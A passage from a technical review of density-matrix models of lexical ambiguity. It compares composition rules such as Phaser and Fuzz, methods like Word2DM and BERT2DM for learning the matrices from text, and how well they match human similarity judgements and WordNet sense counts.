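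If the three queens are equally probable, this method would make "queen rules" true with probability 2/3 and false with probability 1/3, which is more informative than "ambiguous". But "queen rules England" would be true with probability 1/3 and have no meaning with probability 2/3. Senses that don't fit keep their probability until a further step removes them, whereas in the doubled vector model their weight shrinks during composition. The list can also grow with every ambiguous word, while the density matrix of a sentence has a fixed size. But a list is easier to inspect, and it distinguishes mixtures that produce the same density matrix.

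Marsden's criticism is therefore a good reason not to use doubling as a general method, but it is a weak objection to density matrices built from word vectors.

### Four shortcuts

Meyer and Lewis note that the arrays for verbs quickly become very large, so they give every word, including adjectives and verbs, a density matrix of the same size and use a fixed rule for how one word acts on another. In "Bob likes old cars", *old* acts on *cars*, *likes* acts on *old cars*, and *Bob* acts on *likes old cars*.

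Let N be the matrix of a noun and A the matrix of a context word that acts on it. There are four common rules:

- **Add:** A + N
- **Mult:** A ⊙ N, which multiplies each entry of A by the entry of N in the same position
- **Fuzz:** a₁P₁NP₁ + a₂P₂NP₂ + …, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of A, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the outer products of its eigenvectors
- **Phaser:** √A N √A, where √A has the same eigenvectors as A and the square roots of its eigenvalues

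Coecke and Meichanetzidis (2020) compared Fuzz and Phaser, both named after guitar pedals, in *Meaning Updating of Density Matrices*, which is about texts where each new sentence changes what the reader knows about a character. Fuzz came from earlier work on language, and Phaser from a quantum version of Bayesian inference. Coecke and Meichanetzidis reject the ordinary matrix product AN because it isn't always a density matrix. They also reject Mult as a general rule because it gives the same result whichever word acts on the other.

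Suppose *bank* has the diagonal (0.7, 0.3) and the context word is *muddy*, with the diagonal (0.1, 0.9). Phaser gives

√0.1 × 0.7 × √0.1 = 0.07 and √0.9 × 0.3 × √0.9 = 0.27

Dividing by their sum, 0.34, gives 0.206 for the financial sense and 0.794 for the river sense. This is Bayes' rule, with the noun's weights as prior probabilities and the context's weights as likelihoods. The entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.509.

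The divisor, 0.34, is tr(AN), the same quantity that measures the similarity of two words. A very small value means the context hardly fits the noun, but rescaling the result loses this information. Coecke and Meichanetzidis proved that rescaling is unavoidable. Phaser preserves the trace of every noun only if it changes nothing, and Fuzz only if all its weights are 1.

Entropy can also rise. If the noun has the diagonal (0.9, 0.1), the same context gives both senses 0.09, an even split, and raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. This is correct, since strong evidence against a strong expectation should leave a hearer unsure. A correct update can therefore make a word less pure, although Piedeleu and colleagues equate disambiguation with purification.

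The table compares the four rules when *muddy* acts on *bank* and on *flood insurance*, which is the pure state in the direction (1, 1)/√2. All results are rescaled to trace 1.

| Rule | Sense weights of *bank* | Entropy of *bank* | Entropy of *flood insurance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Add | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.471 |
| Mult | 0.206 and 0.794 | 0.509 | 0.325 |
| Fuzz | 0.206 and 0.794 | 0.509 | 0.325 |
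| Phaser | 0.206 and 0.794 | 0.509 | 0 |

Add makes *bank* more ambiguous because it treats the phrase as meaning either the context word or the noun. The financial sense therefore keeps a large weight even though the context makes that sense unlikely.

Mult agrees with Fuzz here only because the axes are the senses. On the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the matrix of *bank* has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), and that of *muddy* has the rows (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5). Multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling gives weights of 0.34 and 0.66 for the two senses, instead of 0.206 and 0.794. With trained vectors, Mult's result therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Fuzz and Phaser each give the same result on any perpendicular axes.

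However, Mult has a basis in the full model. Piedeleu and colleagues describe a method that adds up the vectors of all the nouns an adjective modifies in a corpus and places the total on the diagonal of a matrix. Applying this matrix to a noun's vector multiplies that vector by the total, entry by entry, and doubling the operation gives Mult.

### Where Fuzz and Phaser differ

Two matrices commute if AN = NA, which for density matrices means that they share a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Fuzz and Phaser give the same result when the matrices commute, but can differ when they don't. If the noun's matrix is written on axes that are the eigenvectors of A, and the eigenvalues aᵢ of A are all different, both rules multiply the diagonal entry in row i by aᵢ. Fuzz sets every off-diagonal entry to 0, while Phaser multiplies the entry in row i and column j by √(aᵢaⱼ).

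For *flood insurance*, all four entries of the noun's matrix N are 0.5. After rescaling, Fuzz gives the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.9), which is a mixture. Phaser gives the rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), which is the pure state of the vector (0.316, 0.949). Phaser always turns a pure noun into a pure phrase, because if N = vvᵀ, then √A N √A is the outer product of √A v with itself.

Fuzz represents uncertainty about which property the context word refers to by applying each property separately and mixing the results. Coecke and Meichanetzidis give the example of *black*, which can mean a colour or a genre of art. In *black door* only the colour leaves a sizeable result, and in *black poem* only the genre does. In *black metal* both do, so the phrase remains ambiguous. When a pure noun is compatible with both senses of an adjective, Fuzz can preserve the adjective's ambiguity but Phaser can't.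 However, Fuzz separates the senses of the context word correctly only if they are perpendicular, because otherwise the eigenvectors of the word's density matrix are not its senses.

Both rules give results that depend on which word acts on the other. If *flood insurance* acts on *muddy* instead, Phaser returns *flood insurance* itself. But swapping the two words never changes the eigenvalues of Phaser's result, so you can't tell from a phrase's entropy which word acted on which.

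The order of successive updates matters too. In "Door turns red. Door turns black", an example from Coecke and Meichanetzidis, the two colours are pure states that aren't perpendicular. The door ends up black, but if the sentences are reversed it ends up red. Order should matter for events like these, but in a description such as *old wooden door* the order of the adjectives should make little difference. It makes no difference if the adjectives' matrices commute.

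A more theoretical problem is that, although both rules are completely positive maps on the noun for any fixed context word, neither is one on the two words together. They therefore lie outside the doubled model. Coecke and Meichanetzidis bring them back in by using nested density matrices, in the version that mixes twice. The combined rule is

Σₖ yₖ (Σᵢ xᵢₖPᵢₖ) N (Σⱼ xⱼₖPⱼₖ)

where the x's and y's are weights and each Pᵢₖ projects onto a direction or a larger subspace. With only the outer sum, over k, this is Fuzz. With only the inner sums, it is Phaser. An adjective can then have several distinct senses, each made up of several properties.

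### When the context word replaces the noun

Phaser fails badly when the context word is a pure state. Let its matrix be P = uuᵀ, where u has length 1. P is its own square root, so the rule becomes

PNP = u(uᵀNu)uᵀ = (uᵀNu)P

uᵀNu is a single number, the noun's score along u. Rescaling removes it and leaves P, so the phrase has the same matrix as the context word, with zero entropy, whatever the noun was. The only exception is a noun with a score of 0, which gives a matrix of zeros that can't be rescaled. If *river* is pure, then *river bank*, *river boat* and *river police* all have the same matrix as *river*. Fuzz has the same flaw, because its formula is also PNP when P has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

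The flaw is easy to miss in small examples. If the only dimensions are the two senses of *bank*, replacing *bank* with *river* looks like perfect disambiguation. In the door example, Coecke and Meichanetzidis consider only the door's colour, so replacing red with black is correct. In a space that also represented the kind of object, the replacement would erase the information that the object is a door, along with its old colour.

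It would help if the context word had several large eigenvalues. A projector onto a subspace with many dimensions removes only the part of the noun that lies outside that subspace. Coecke and Meichanetzidis introduce such updates with a projector of this kind, for the property of being a dog. But if mixtures represent ambiguity, a word with one clear meaning has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Phaser therefore needs context words to be mixed for another reason, such as being general terms that cover many cases.

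The full doubled model doesn't have this problem. In that model, a pure adjective is a single matrix K, and KNKᵀ can preserve much of the noun, as it did for *flooded bank*. The problem arises because the shortcut represents the adjective with a matrix no larger than the noun's. It also makes low entropy after Phaser weak evidence of disambiguation. Comparisons with human judgements are needed to tell whether the context selected a sense or replaced the noun.

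### Ambiguous sentence structure

Some phrases are ambiguous even though each of their words has only one meaning. *Tall person from Spain* can mean a person from Spain who is tall by general standards, or one who is tall for someone from Spain. In *Density Matrices with metric for Derivational Ambiguity*, Correia, Moortgat and Stoof (2019) extended density matrices to such cases.

One approach replaces the pregroup grammar with an older grammar by Lambek, in which each grammatical analysis corresponds to a small program for computing the meaning. For *tall person from Spain*, one program combines *tall* with *person* and then adds *from Spain*, while the other combines *person* with *from Spain* first. Both produce a density matrix in the same noun space, so when the phrase is part of a longer sentence, nothing marks which reading each matrix came from.

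Correia and colleagues solve this with several copies of the noun space, called subsystems. Matrices in different copies don't interact. They arrange the contractions so that one reading ends up in the first copy and the other in the third. Permutation operators, which physicists use for identical particles, swap the labels of the copies and so turn the calculation for one reading into the calculation for the other without changing the numbers in the words' matrices.

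The paper also introduces a metric, a rule for computing dot products when the axes need not be perpendicular. The metric preserves the difference between words that combine with something on their left and words that combine with something on their right. Ordinary DisCoCat loses this difference when it turns the types into vector spaces.

In principle, this approach could then represent a phrase with both ambiguous words and an ambiguous structure, using mixtures for the words and separate copies for the structures. Correia and colleagues worked through their example symbolically, without trained word vectors. A practical system would also need to estimate how likely each reading is, because the separate copies alone don't provide this.

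## How are density matrices learned from text?

The composition rules require a density matrix for each word. One way to build these matrices from a corpus is to find vectors for each word's senses and then mix them. Another is to train the matrices directly. Meyer and Lewis introduced three methods, Word2DM, multi-sense Word2DM and BERT2DM, and compared them with a simpler baseline, Context2DM. All their matrices are 17 × 17, so each has 289 entries, close to the 300 in the word vectors they used for comparison.

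### Clustering the contexts of a word

Piedeleu and colleagues use a variant of Schütze's clustering method from 1998 and mix the resulting sense vectors. Their input is ukWaC, a corpus of 2 billion words of English. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every word a vector with 2,000 entries, one for each of the most frequent content words. Each entry is the ratio p(c|t)/p(c), which compares how often the context word c occurs within five words of the target t with how often it occurs overall.
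2. For each sentence that contains the target word, average the vectors of the other words in the sentence.
3. Cluster these averages with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with every context in its own group and keeps merging similar groups.
4. Use the centre of each cluster as a sense vector, and the cluster's share of the word's occurrences as its probability.
5. Multiply the outer product of each sense vector by its probability and add up the results.

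The first step uses the corpus's grammatical labels to give the noun *book* and the verb *book* separate vectors, which removes that kind of ambiguity before clustering starts. For a transitive verb, the procedure takes the outer product of the subject and object vectors in each context and adds up the products within each cluster, which gives one array per sense.

The sense vectors are averages of vectors that are themselves ambiguous. For example, *port* is one of the most typical words in the ship cluster for *vessel*, but its vector also reflects any texts about wine. Averaging over thousands of contexts reduces the influence of these other meanings but doesn't remove it.

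Context2DM is a smaller version of the same idea. It uses 17-dimensional word2vec vectors. For each occurrence of a word, it adds up the vectors of the surrounding words, then groups these sums into two to ten clusters. To get the word's density matrix, it adds up the outer products of each cluster centre with itself and divides the result by its trace.

The resulting matrices are close to pure. On the four sets of ambiguous verbs that Meyer and Lewis used, the average entropy was between 0.17 and 0.34. If a matrix is built from two equally long cluster centres, the cosine between them must be about 0.78 to 0.92 to give entropies this low. The centres therefore point in similar directions, or one is much longer than the rest. Similar directions would be unsurprising, since sums of many word vectors all contain a lot of general vocabulary.

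### Word2DM

Word2DM skips the clustering and trains the matrix with the objective of skip-gram, the word2vec method that pulls a word towards its neighbours and away from noise words. Changing the entries of a density matrix freely could give it a negative eigenvalue. Word2DM therefore trains another matrix, B, and computes the word's matrix as

A = BBᵀ = b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ + …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the columns of B. This can't produce a negative eigenvalue, because xᵀBBᵀx is the squared length of Bᵀx for any vector x. Dividing by the trace then gives a density matrix.

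Every word starts with two random matrices, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a context word. For each target t and neighbour c in the corpus, the algorithm draws five noise words and adjusts the B matrices to increase

log σ(tr(AₜA_c)) + Σₖ log σ(−tr(AₜAₖ))

This is the skip-gram objective with the dot product replaced by the trace measure of similarity. After training, the algorithm keeps the target matrices.

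Meyer and Lewis prove that the similarity tr(AₜA_c) equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of Bₜ and every column of B_c. This reduces the matrix multiplications for each pair of words from three to one.

The shortcut also reveals a weakness in Word2DM. The similarity is a sum of squares, so it can't fall below 0, and since σ(0) = 0.5, the classifier always gives a noise word at least a 50% chance of being a genuine neighbour. Skip-gram can bring that probability close to 0 by making the dot product with a noise word strongly negative.

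### Why Word2DM doesn't separate senses

The gradient of the objective gives the direction in which training moves Bₜ. Suppose Bₜ changes by a small matrix D. Ignoring the term with D twice, the similarity tr(BₜBₜᵀA_c) changes by

tr(DBₜᵀA_c) + tr(BₜDᵀA_c) = 2 tr(DᵀA_cBₜ)

so its gradient with respect to Bₜ is 2A_cBₜ. The supplement to the paper by Meyer and Lewis reaches the same expression one entry at a time. Including the noise words, the gradient of the whole objective is

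2[(1 − σ(tr(AₜA_c)))A_c − Σₖ σ(tr(AₜAₖ))Aₖ]Bₜ

(The supplement's final formula has a plus sign before the noise words, but its own derivation gives a minus.)

The expression in square brackets is a single matrix that multiplies every column of Bₜ. When *bank* occurs near *loan*, one matrix acts on all the columns, and when *bank* occurs near *river*, another matrix acts on all of them. Two columns that start out equal therefore stay equal, and nothing assigns the financial contexts to one column and the riverside contexts to another.

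The objective has the same value for all sets of columns that give the same A. For example, replacing b₁ and b₂ with (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2 changes neither A nor the objective. So even if the columns happened to match the senses of a word, nothing in the objective would keep them that way.

This alone doesn't make A a pure state. The random columns initially point in different directions, so A can gain weight along both *loan* and *river*. But the supplement describes a second problem, which makes it hard to add a sense that the matrix doesn't yet contain. If the target and the neighbour have a similarity near 0, all the dot products between their columns are near 0, and A_cBₜ is also close to 0.

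Suppose *bank* has a single column, (1, 0.01), because it has so far appeared mostly in financial contexts during training. When it next occurs beside *river*, whose column is (0, 1), the gradient from this neighbour is about (0, 0.01). Skip-gram with the same vectors would give about (0, 0.50), which is fifty times as large. If the column for *bank* were exactly (1, 0), Word2DM's update would be zero, and *bank* could never learn the river sense from *river*. Word2DM makes almost no correction when a word and its neighbour are least similar, which is when skip-gram makes its largest corrections.

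Meyer and Lewis trained the model with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's update according to the size of its recent gradients. This rescaling can enlarge small updates, and it means that the columns no longer all change by the same matrix, but it still doesn't match columns with contexts.

The trained matrices are nearly pure. Their average entropy on the four sets of verbs was between 0.10 and 0.25, while the maximum for a 17 × 17 matrix is ln 17 = 2.83. These low values are consistent with one direction growing early in training and the others remaining much smaller, although no experiment isolated the cause.

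### Multi-sense Word2DM

Multi-sense Word2DM makes each column of B a sense vector and trains the columns separately. Each word has five or ten columns, depending on the version, and one additional vector for its role as a context word. For each occurrence of a target word, the algorithm:

1. adds up the context vectors of the surrounding words to get a vector c;
2. finds the target's column b that is most similar to c;
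3. draws noise words with context vectors n₁, n₂ and so on, and adjusts the vectors to increase log σ(b · c) + Σₖ log σ(−nₖ · b).

The target's other columns don't change. A column of *bank* that starts slightly closer to financial contexts is updated on the next financial context, moves towards it, and becomes more likely to be updated on the one after that. Another column can specialise in rivers in the same way. The update for b contains the term (1 − σ(b · c))c, as in skip-gram, so it doesn't vanish when b and c are dissimilar.

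Multi-sense Word2DM trains a multi-sense vector model much like that of Neelakantan and colleagues. One difference is that their model chooses a sense by comparing the context with a separate cluster of past contexts, while Multi-sense Word2DM compares the context with the sense's own column. It builds the density matrix only after training, by summing the outer products of the columns, so any advantage over ordinary multi-sense vectors must come from how the merged matrix behaves in composition.

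The versions also differ in how they choose the column. Two use the cosine and two use the dot product, which favours long columns. For example, with the columns (3, 1) and (0.2, 0.6) and the context (0.1, 1), the second column has the higher cosine (0.98 against 0.41), but the first has the higher dot product (1.3 against 0.62). The dot product can therefore select a column that has grown long even when another column fits the context better.

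The separate training does produce more mixed matrices. For the five-sense cosine version, the average entropy of the verbs was between 0.95 and 1.44.

However, high entropy doesn't prove that the columns are real senses. Even a word with one meaning has its contexts split among five or ten columns. If a column is never the most similar one, it keeps its random starting values, and the last step still adds its outer product to the matrix.

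The merging step also loses the sign of each vector, because b and −b have the same outer product. Training uses ordinary dot products, where a negative value means two vectors are dissimilar. The trace measure squares these products, so it gives two sense vectors the same similarity whether their cosine is −0.5 or 0.5.

### BERT2DM

BERT2DM uses BERT's contextual embeddings, which give a word such as *bank* different vectors in a sentence about loans and one about fishing. It runs BERT on a corpus and stores a vector for every occurrence of every word, averaging the vectors of the pieces if BERT splits the word. After discarding very common words such as *the*, it reduces each remaining vector to 17 numbers. For each word, it then adds up the outer products xᵢxᵢᵀ of the word's reduced vectors x₁, …, x_N. BERT2DM mixes uses of a word, much as the model of Blacoe and colleagues mixed documents,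 so it doesn't need a preset number of senses.

To see what this matrix contains, let μ be the average of the word's N vectors, and write each vector as xᵢ = μ + dᵢ. The deviations dᵢ add up to zero, so the products of μ with the deviations cancel, which leaves

(1/N) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ = μμᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The left side is the uncentred second-moment matrix, which is BERT2DM's matrix apart from its scale. The first term on the right is the outer product of the average vector with itself, which is a pure state once scaled. The second is the covariance matrix, which measures how the vectors vary around their average. BERT2DM therefore represents a word by its average embedding and how its embeddings vary between occurrences.

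Senses are only one source of that variation. If a word has two senses with centres m₁ and m₂ and shares p and 1 − p, the covariance matrix equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ

plus the average covariance within each sense. An unambiguous word that occurs in many kinds of sentence can thus have a higher entropy than a homonym that occurs in only two kinds.

A long average vector has the opposite effect and makes the matrix look purer than it should, given how distinct the senses are. Suppose the financial occurrences of *bank* all have the vector (4, 1) and the riverside ones (4, −1), with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The second number separates the senses perfectly. But the first number, which both senses share, dominates the matrix, so after division by the trace the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.20 instead of the 0.61 for perpendicular senses.

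Subtracting the shared part can make the two senses indistinguishable. Here it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have the same outer product, so the matrix would be pure. Meyer and Lewis tried reducing the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which first subtracts the average over all words, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which doesn't. Neither was clearly better on word similarity. Even with PCA, an individual word's matrix is uncentred, because the word's own average usually differs from the average over all words.

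The reduction to 17 numbers can also discard differences between senses. It keeps the directions that matter most across the whole vocabulary, and these may not include the one that separates the two senses of *bank*. Corpus size matters too, because a word that occurs once always gets a pure state, and the basic version used only 10 million words.

Two further versions cluster each word's embeddings before the reduction and use only the cluster centres, which made it feasible to process 20 million words. The clusters were meant to correspond to senses, but these versions did worse on word similarity.

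### Do the weights match how often each sense occurs?

In the definition of a density matrix, the weight of a sense is its probability. The learning methods set the weights differently:

| Method | What determines the weight of a sense |
|---|---|
| Piedeleu and colleagues | its share of the word's occurrences |
| Context2DM | the squared length of its cluster centre |
| Word2DM | nothing, since it has no separate senses |
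| Multi-sense Word2DM | the squared length of its column |
| BERT2DM without clustering | its number of occurrences times their average squared length |

Piedeleu and colleagues' method follows the definition directly, provided the sense vectors have length 1. BERT2DM comes close if a word's embeddings have similar lengths. Its clustered versions no longer follow the definition closely unless they weight each cluster's centre by the cluster's size, which the published algorithm does not do.

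Context2DM ignores cluster size. Suppose *bank* has 800 financial contexts whose centre has length 1, and 200 riverside contexts whose centre has length 1.2. The financial sense then gets a weight of 1/2.44 = 0.41 and the river sense gets 1.44/2.44 = 0.59, although the financial sense is four times as common. A cluster's centre is longer when its contexts resemble each other, so the weight partly measures how similar a sense's contexts are.

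For multi-sense Word2DM, each column can be written as its length times a vector of length 1. After division by the trace, the weight of sense i is therefore

pᵢ = |bᵢ|² / (|b₁|² + |b₂|² + …)

where |bᵢ| is the length of column i. Columns with lengths 2 and 1 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

There is little reason to expect these weights to equal the frequencies of the senses. With the context vectors fixed, a column settles where the pull from its genuine contexts balances the push from the noise words. Each occurrence of the sense adds one genuine context and a fixed number of noise words, so doubling the occurrences doubles both the pull and the push and leaves the balance point unchanged. Frequency has an indirect effect, because a rarely chosen column may not reach its balance point before training ends. But a column's length at its balance point depends on how distinctive its contexts are,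 so a rare technical sense could end up with more weight than a common one.

Meyer and Lewis did not test whether column lengths track sense frequency. A simple alternative to relying on the lengths would be to count how often training chooses each column, scale the columns to length 1, and use the counts as weights.

### Matrices built from WordNet

A dictionary can replace the search for senses. *Compositional Hyponymy with Positive Operators* (Lewis, 2019) builds matrices from WordNet, a hand-made database that lists, among other things, the more specific terms under each word. The method collects the terms below a word at every level, looks up their vectors in trained embeddings such as GloVe, and adds up each vector's outer product with itself.

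A small example has the dimensions *furry*, *domestic*, *working* and *aquatic*. The vectors are (3, 4, 0, 0) for *pug*, (0, 5, 0, 6) for *goldfish* and (5, 5, 0, 0) for *tabby*. Adding their outer products gives a matrix for *pet* with the eigenvalues 100.52, 35.21, 0.25 and 0. Only two eigenvalues are large, although the matrix combines three vectors, because *pug* and *tabby* point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99.

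Lewis doesn't divide by the trace, so general words tend to have larger matrices than specific ones. This makes full entailment possible in the Löwner order, whereas a trace of 1 would rule it out. Subtracting *goldfish* from *pet* leaves *pug* plus *tabby*, which has no negative eigenvalue, so *goldfish* fully entails *pet*.

These matrices mainly represent generality, but they include ambiguity wherever WordNet lists terms under different senses of a word. *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Lewis, 2020) gives the example of *rocket*, whose list contains *Stinger* and *takeoff booster* as well as *arugula*. That version gives every term the same weight, so the weight of a sense depends on how many terms WordNet lists under it. The missile sense of *rocket* therefore outweighs the salad sense, even in a corpus of recipes. Coverage is also limited because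 GloVe had vectors for only a third to a half of the listed terms.

Lewis also tried to extract the lists from text automatically, using patterns such as "y such as x". The results were noisy (one extracted pair lists Rome as a European country), and the matrices built from them performed poorly. The patterns also don't work for verbs, so in that version a verb's matrix combines the vectors of its frequent arguments, such as subjects and objects.

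### Work from 2025 and 2026

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer a new way to learn a density matrix of senses for each word from plain text. *Quantum Methods for Managing Ambiguity in Natural Language Processing* (Eisinger, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) still cites the 2020 methods for this purpose, along with Bruhn's 2022 work on learning such matrices with quantum circuits. The paper's own mixtures represent different grammatical readings of a sentence, such as whether *it* refers to the dog or to the vase the dog broke.

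*Universal language model with the intervention of quantum theory* (2025) defines a word's density matrix as a mixture of the word's senses, each of which is a sum of sememes, the smallest units of meaning. The list of senses comes from a dictionary and is not learned from a corpus.

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same formula to represent uncertainty about the next word. Its density matrix mixes the embeddings of the possible next words or word pieces, weighted by a language model's probabilities. If two candidates each have probability 0.5 and their embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the matrix is nearly pure. If the embeddings are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 0.5. The entropy therefore depends on how different the likely next words are, not on how many senses any of them has.

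## Do density matrices pick the right sense in context?

Most of the evidence comes from Meyer and Lewis, who tested their matrices on four sets of phrases with an ambiguous verb. On three of the four, their best result agreed with human judgements slightly better than any of the word vectors or sentence encoders they compared it with. It is less clear that the mixtures of senses were responsible for this advantage.

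### Four sets of ambiguous verbs

Each item in these data sets is a pair of phrases that differ only in the verb. The first phrase contains an ambiguous verb, such as *file* in "young woman file long nail". The second replaces it with a landmark, a verb that matches one sense of the ambiguous verb, such as *smooth* or *register* for *file*. People rated how similar the two phrases are in meaning. A good model should assign "young woman file long nail" a higher similarity to the version with *smooth* than to the one with *register*.

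| Data set | Pairs | Raters | Phrase | Landmark that fits | Landmark that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2008 | 120 | 53 | value slump | decline | slouch |
| GS2011 | 200 | 25 | people buy house | purchase | bribe |
| GS2012 | 194 | 50 | local family run small hotel | operate | move |
| KS2013 | 194 | 43 | young woman file long nail | smooth | register |

A model's score is the Spearman correlation between the similarities it computes and the human ratings. The score is 1 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as people do, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

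Meyer and Lewis combined the matrices using Add, Mult, Phaser and a rule they call Tensor, and also tried the verb's matrix alone. They compared these methods with three kinds of 300-entry word vector (word2vec, GloVe and FastText), trained on the same corpora as multi-sense Word2DM. They also tested BERT and two versions of InferSent as sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector.

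Multi-sense Word2DM with Phaser had the best density-matrix score on every data set. The last two columns of the table give the scores for a single version, which has five senses per word and uses the cosine to choose which sense to train.

| Data set | Best density matrix | Best baseline | Single version, verb alone | Single version, Phaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2008 | 0.328 | 0.397 (GloVe, Tensor) | 0.235 | 0.328 |
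| GS2011 | 0.365 | 0.304 (GloVe, verb alone) | 0.187 | 0.365 |
| GS2012 | 0.500 | 0.471 (BERT) | 0.266 | 0.500 |
| KS2013 | 0.345 | 0.314 (BERT) | 0.135 | 0.309 |

A different version, with ten senses and the dot product, leads on KS2013. The five-sense cosine version scores 0.309 there, slightly below BERT's 0.314, so using that version throughout reduces the wins from three out of four to two.

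This comparison is a little harsh on the density-matrix model, because it uses one version of the model throughout but the best baseline for each data set. No single baseline does well everywhere either. Averaged over the four data sets, the five-sense cosine version with Phaser scores 0.376, compared with 0.300 for the best single baseline, GloVe with the verb alone, and 0.298 for BERT. So the result is better than the count of wins suggests, at least for someone who would have chosen that version in advance.

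There was little reason to choose it in advance, though. On GS2012, changing the cosine to the dot product lowers the five-sense score from 0.500 to 0.126, a far larger difference than that between the best density matrix and the best baseline. Each data set also has 50 density-matrix scores (ten models, each used in five ways) but only 15 baseline scores, so density matrices have more chances to get a high top score.

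The samples are also small. With 194 pairs, a correlation of 0.500 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60, which is much wider than the 0.029 lead over BERT. Both models rated the same pairs, so the difference between them may be more certain than that interval suggests. Meyer and Lewis ran significance tests, but they underline both significant improvements and statistically equivalent scores, so the underlining doesn't show which leads are significant.

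### Scoring well without any context

The best baseline on GS2011 is GloVe's vector for the verb alone, which doesn't use the subject or object. It gives *buy* and *purchase* the same similarity in every sentence, so it can't be choosing a sense. It still reaches a correlation of 0.304, and 0.413 on GS2012, because some pairs of verbs are more alike than others whatever the context, and the human ratings reflect this. Part of every correlation in the table therefore measures word similarity rather than disambiguation.

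The difference in score between the verb alone and the whole phrase is a better measure of what the context contributes. Multi-sense Word2DM does well by this measure. Phaser raises the score of its five-sense cosine version on all four data sets, by between 0.093 and 0.234. Add also raises it, but by at most 0.055. GloVe's scores mostly fall when the context is added. On GS2012, for example, its score drops from 0.413 for the verb alone to 0.297 with Add and 0.219 with Mult.

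The matrices are also worse than vectors at representing single words. Meyer and Lewis tested them on five standard sets of word pairs without context, and on each set the best density matrix scored below the best word vector. On SimLex, which is designed to measure similarity rather than association, the best matrix scored 0.290 and the best vector 0.404. On MEN, the scores were 0.682 and 0.781. Multi-sense Word2DM is therefore unlikely to have done well on phrases because it represented single words better. The combination of sense vectors and Phaser seems to help.

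### Is it the mixture that helps?

Meyer and Lewis conclude that their results confirm the value of density matrices over vectors. The baselines they chose leave room for other explanations.

BERT is the strongest baseline on two data sets, but the paper uses it in a weak form. The paper takes the vector of a special token that BERT adds to the start of each sentence, without training BERT further to compare sentences. BERT's original training isn't designed to make the cosine between two such vectors measure similarity. A more natural comparison, which the paper doesn't report, would use BERT's contextual embedding of the verb itself and check whether *file* beside *nail* lies closer to *smooth* than to *register*.

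The word vectors were not composed with Phaser, which is reasonable because Phaser fails when the context word is a pure state. But multi-sense Word2DM therefore differs from the vectors in its sense vectors, its mixtures and its composition rule all at once.

The algebra suggests how to separate these. Suppose the word being modified has the sense columns b₁, b₂ and so on, and the context word has the matrix A. Phaser gives

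√A(b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ + …)√A = (√A b₁)(√A b₁)ᵀ + (√A b₂)(√A b₂)ᵀ + …

The right-hand side transforms each sense separately, then merges them. A program could instead keep the columns in a list without merging them. Only the context word has to be a matrix, because √A depends on all its columns together.

Two controls would be useful, and Meyer and Lewis report neither. The first is to replace the columns of the modified word with their average, which makes that word a pure state, and leave √A as it is. If the score stayed the same, the improvement would not come from the mixture of senses in the modified word. The second is to select the one original column that best fits the context and compare phrases with ordinary cosines. That would show whether mixing the columns works better than choosing one.

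Their other models show that a mixture isn't enough by itself. Context2DM also builds its matrices from several sense vectors per word, and its 20 scores on the four data sets lie between −0.074 and 0.037. None of BERT2DM's 80 scores exceeds 0.187. Both models have handicaps unrelated to mixing. Context2DM is poor even at word similarity, and BERT2DM learned from at most 20 million words, compared with 2.8 billion for multi-sense Word2DM. Still, the good results come from one way of learning the matrices, and they can be credited to density matrices in general only if other ways can match them.

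### Entropy and the number of senses

Correlations with human ratings are an indirect test of whether a matrix represents ambiguity. Von Neumann entropy looks like a more direct test, since it should be higher for words with more senses and fall when context rules some senses out.

Meyer and Lewis tested the first prediction by comparing each word's entropy with the number of senses that WordNet lists for it. The Spearman correlations were:

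| Model | Correlation with WordNet sense count |
|---|---|
| Context2DM | −0.043 |
| Word2DM | 0.112 |
| Multi-sense Word2DM | 0.295 |
| BERT2DM with SVD | 0.418 |
| BERT2DM with PCA | 0.463 |

They take this as evidence that multi-sense Word2DM and BERT2DM represent how ambiguous a word is. But they report no control for word frequency, which could produce much of the correlation. Common words tend to have more dictionary senses. Their matrices also tend to be more mixed, particularly in BERT2DM, where a word that occurs once always has a pure matrix and each further occurrence can add a new direction.

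To see how large the effect of frequency could be, suppose it has a correlation of 0.7 with the number of senses and 0.6 with entropy, and that nothing else connects senses and entropy. The correlation between them would then be about 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is what BERT2DM with SVD achieved. The 0.7 and 0.6 are invented, but the real values would be easy to measure. One could also compare only words of similar frequency.

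BERT2DM's entropy follows WordNet more closely than the other models' entropy does, yet BERT2DM almost always fails to match human judgements of phrases. Its entropy reflects any variation in a word's embeddings, including variation that doesn't separate the senses that matter in a given phrase.

### Entropy before and after composition

Piedeleu and colleagues tested the second prediction on five ambiguous nouns. They combined each noun with two adjectives and two relative clauses, chosen to suit different meanings, and measured the entropy of the results.

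| Noun | Alone | With adjectives | With relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| organ | 0.18 | music 0.10, body 0.13 | that enchants 0.11, that aches 0.08 |
| vessel | 0.25 | blood 0.05, naval 0.07 | that swells 0.16, that sails 0.01 |
| queen | 0.28 | fair 0.05, chess 0.16 | that flies 0.14, that rules 0.16 |
| nail | 0.19 | rusty 0.04, finger 0.11 | that gleams 0.06, that grows 0.14 |
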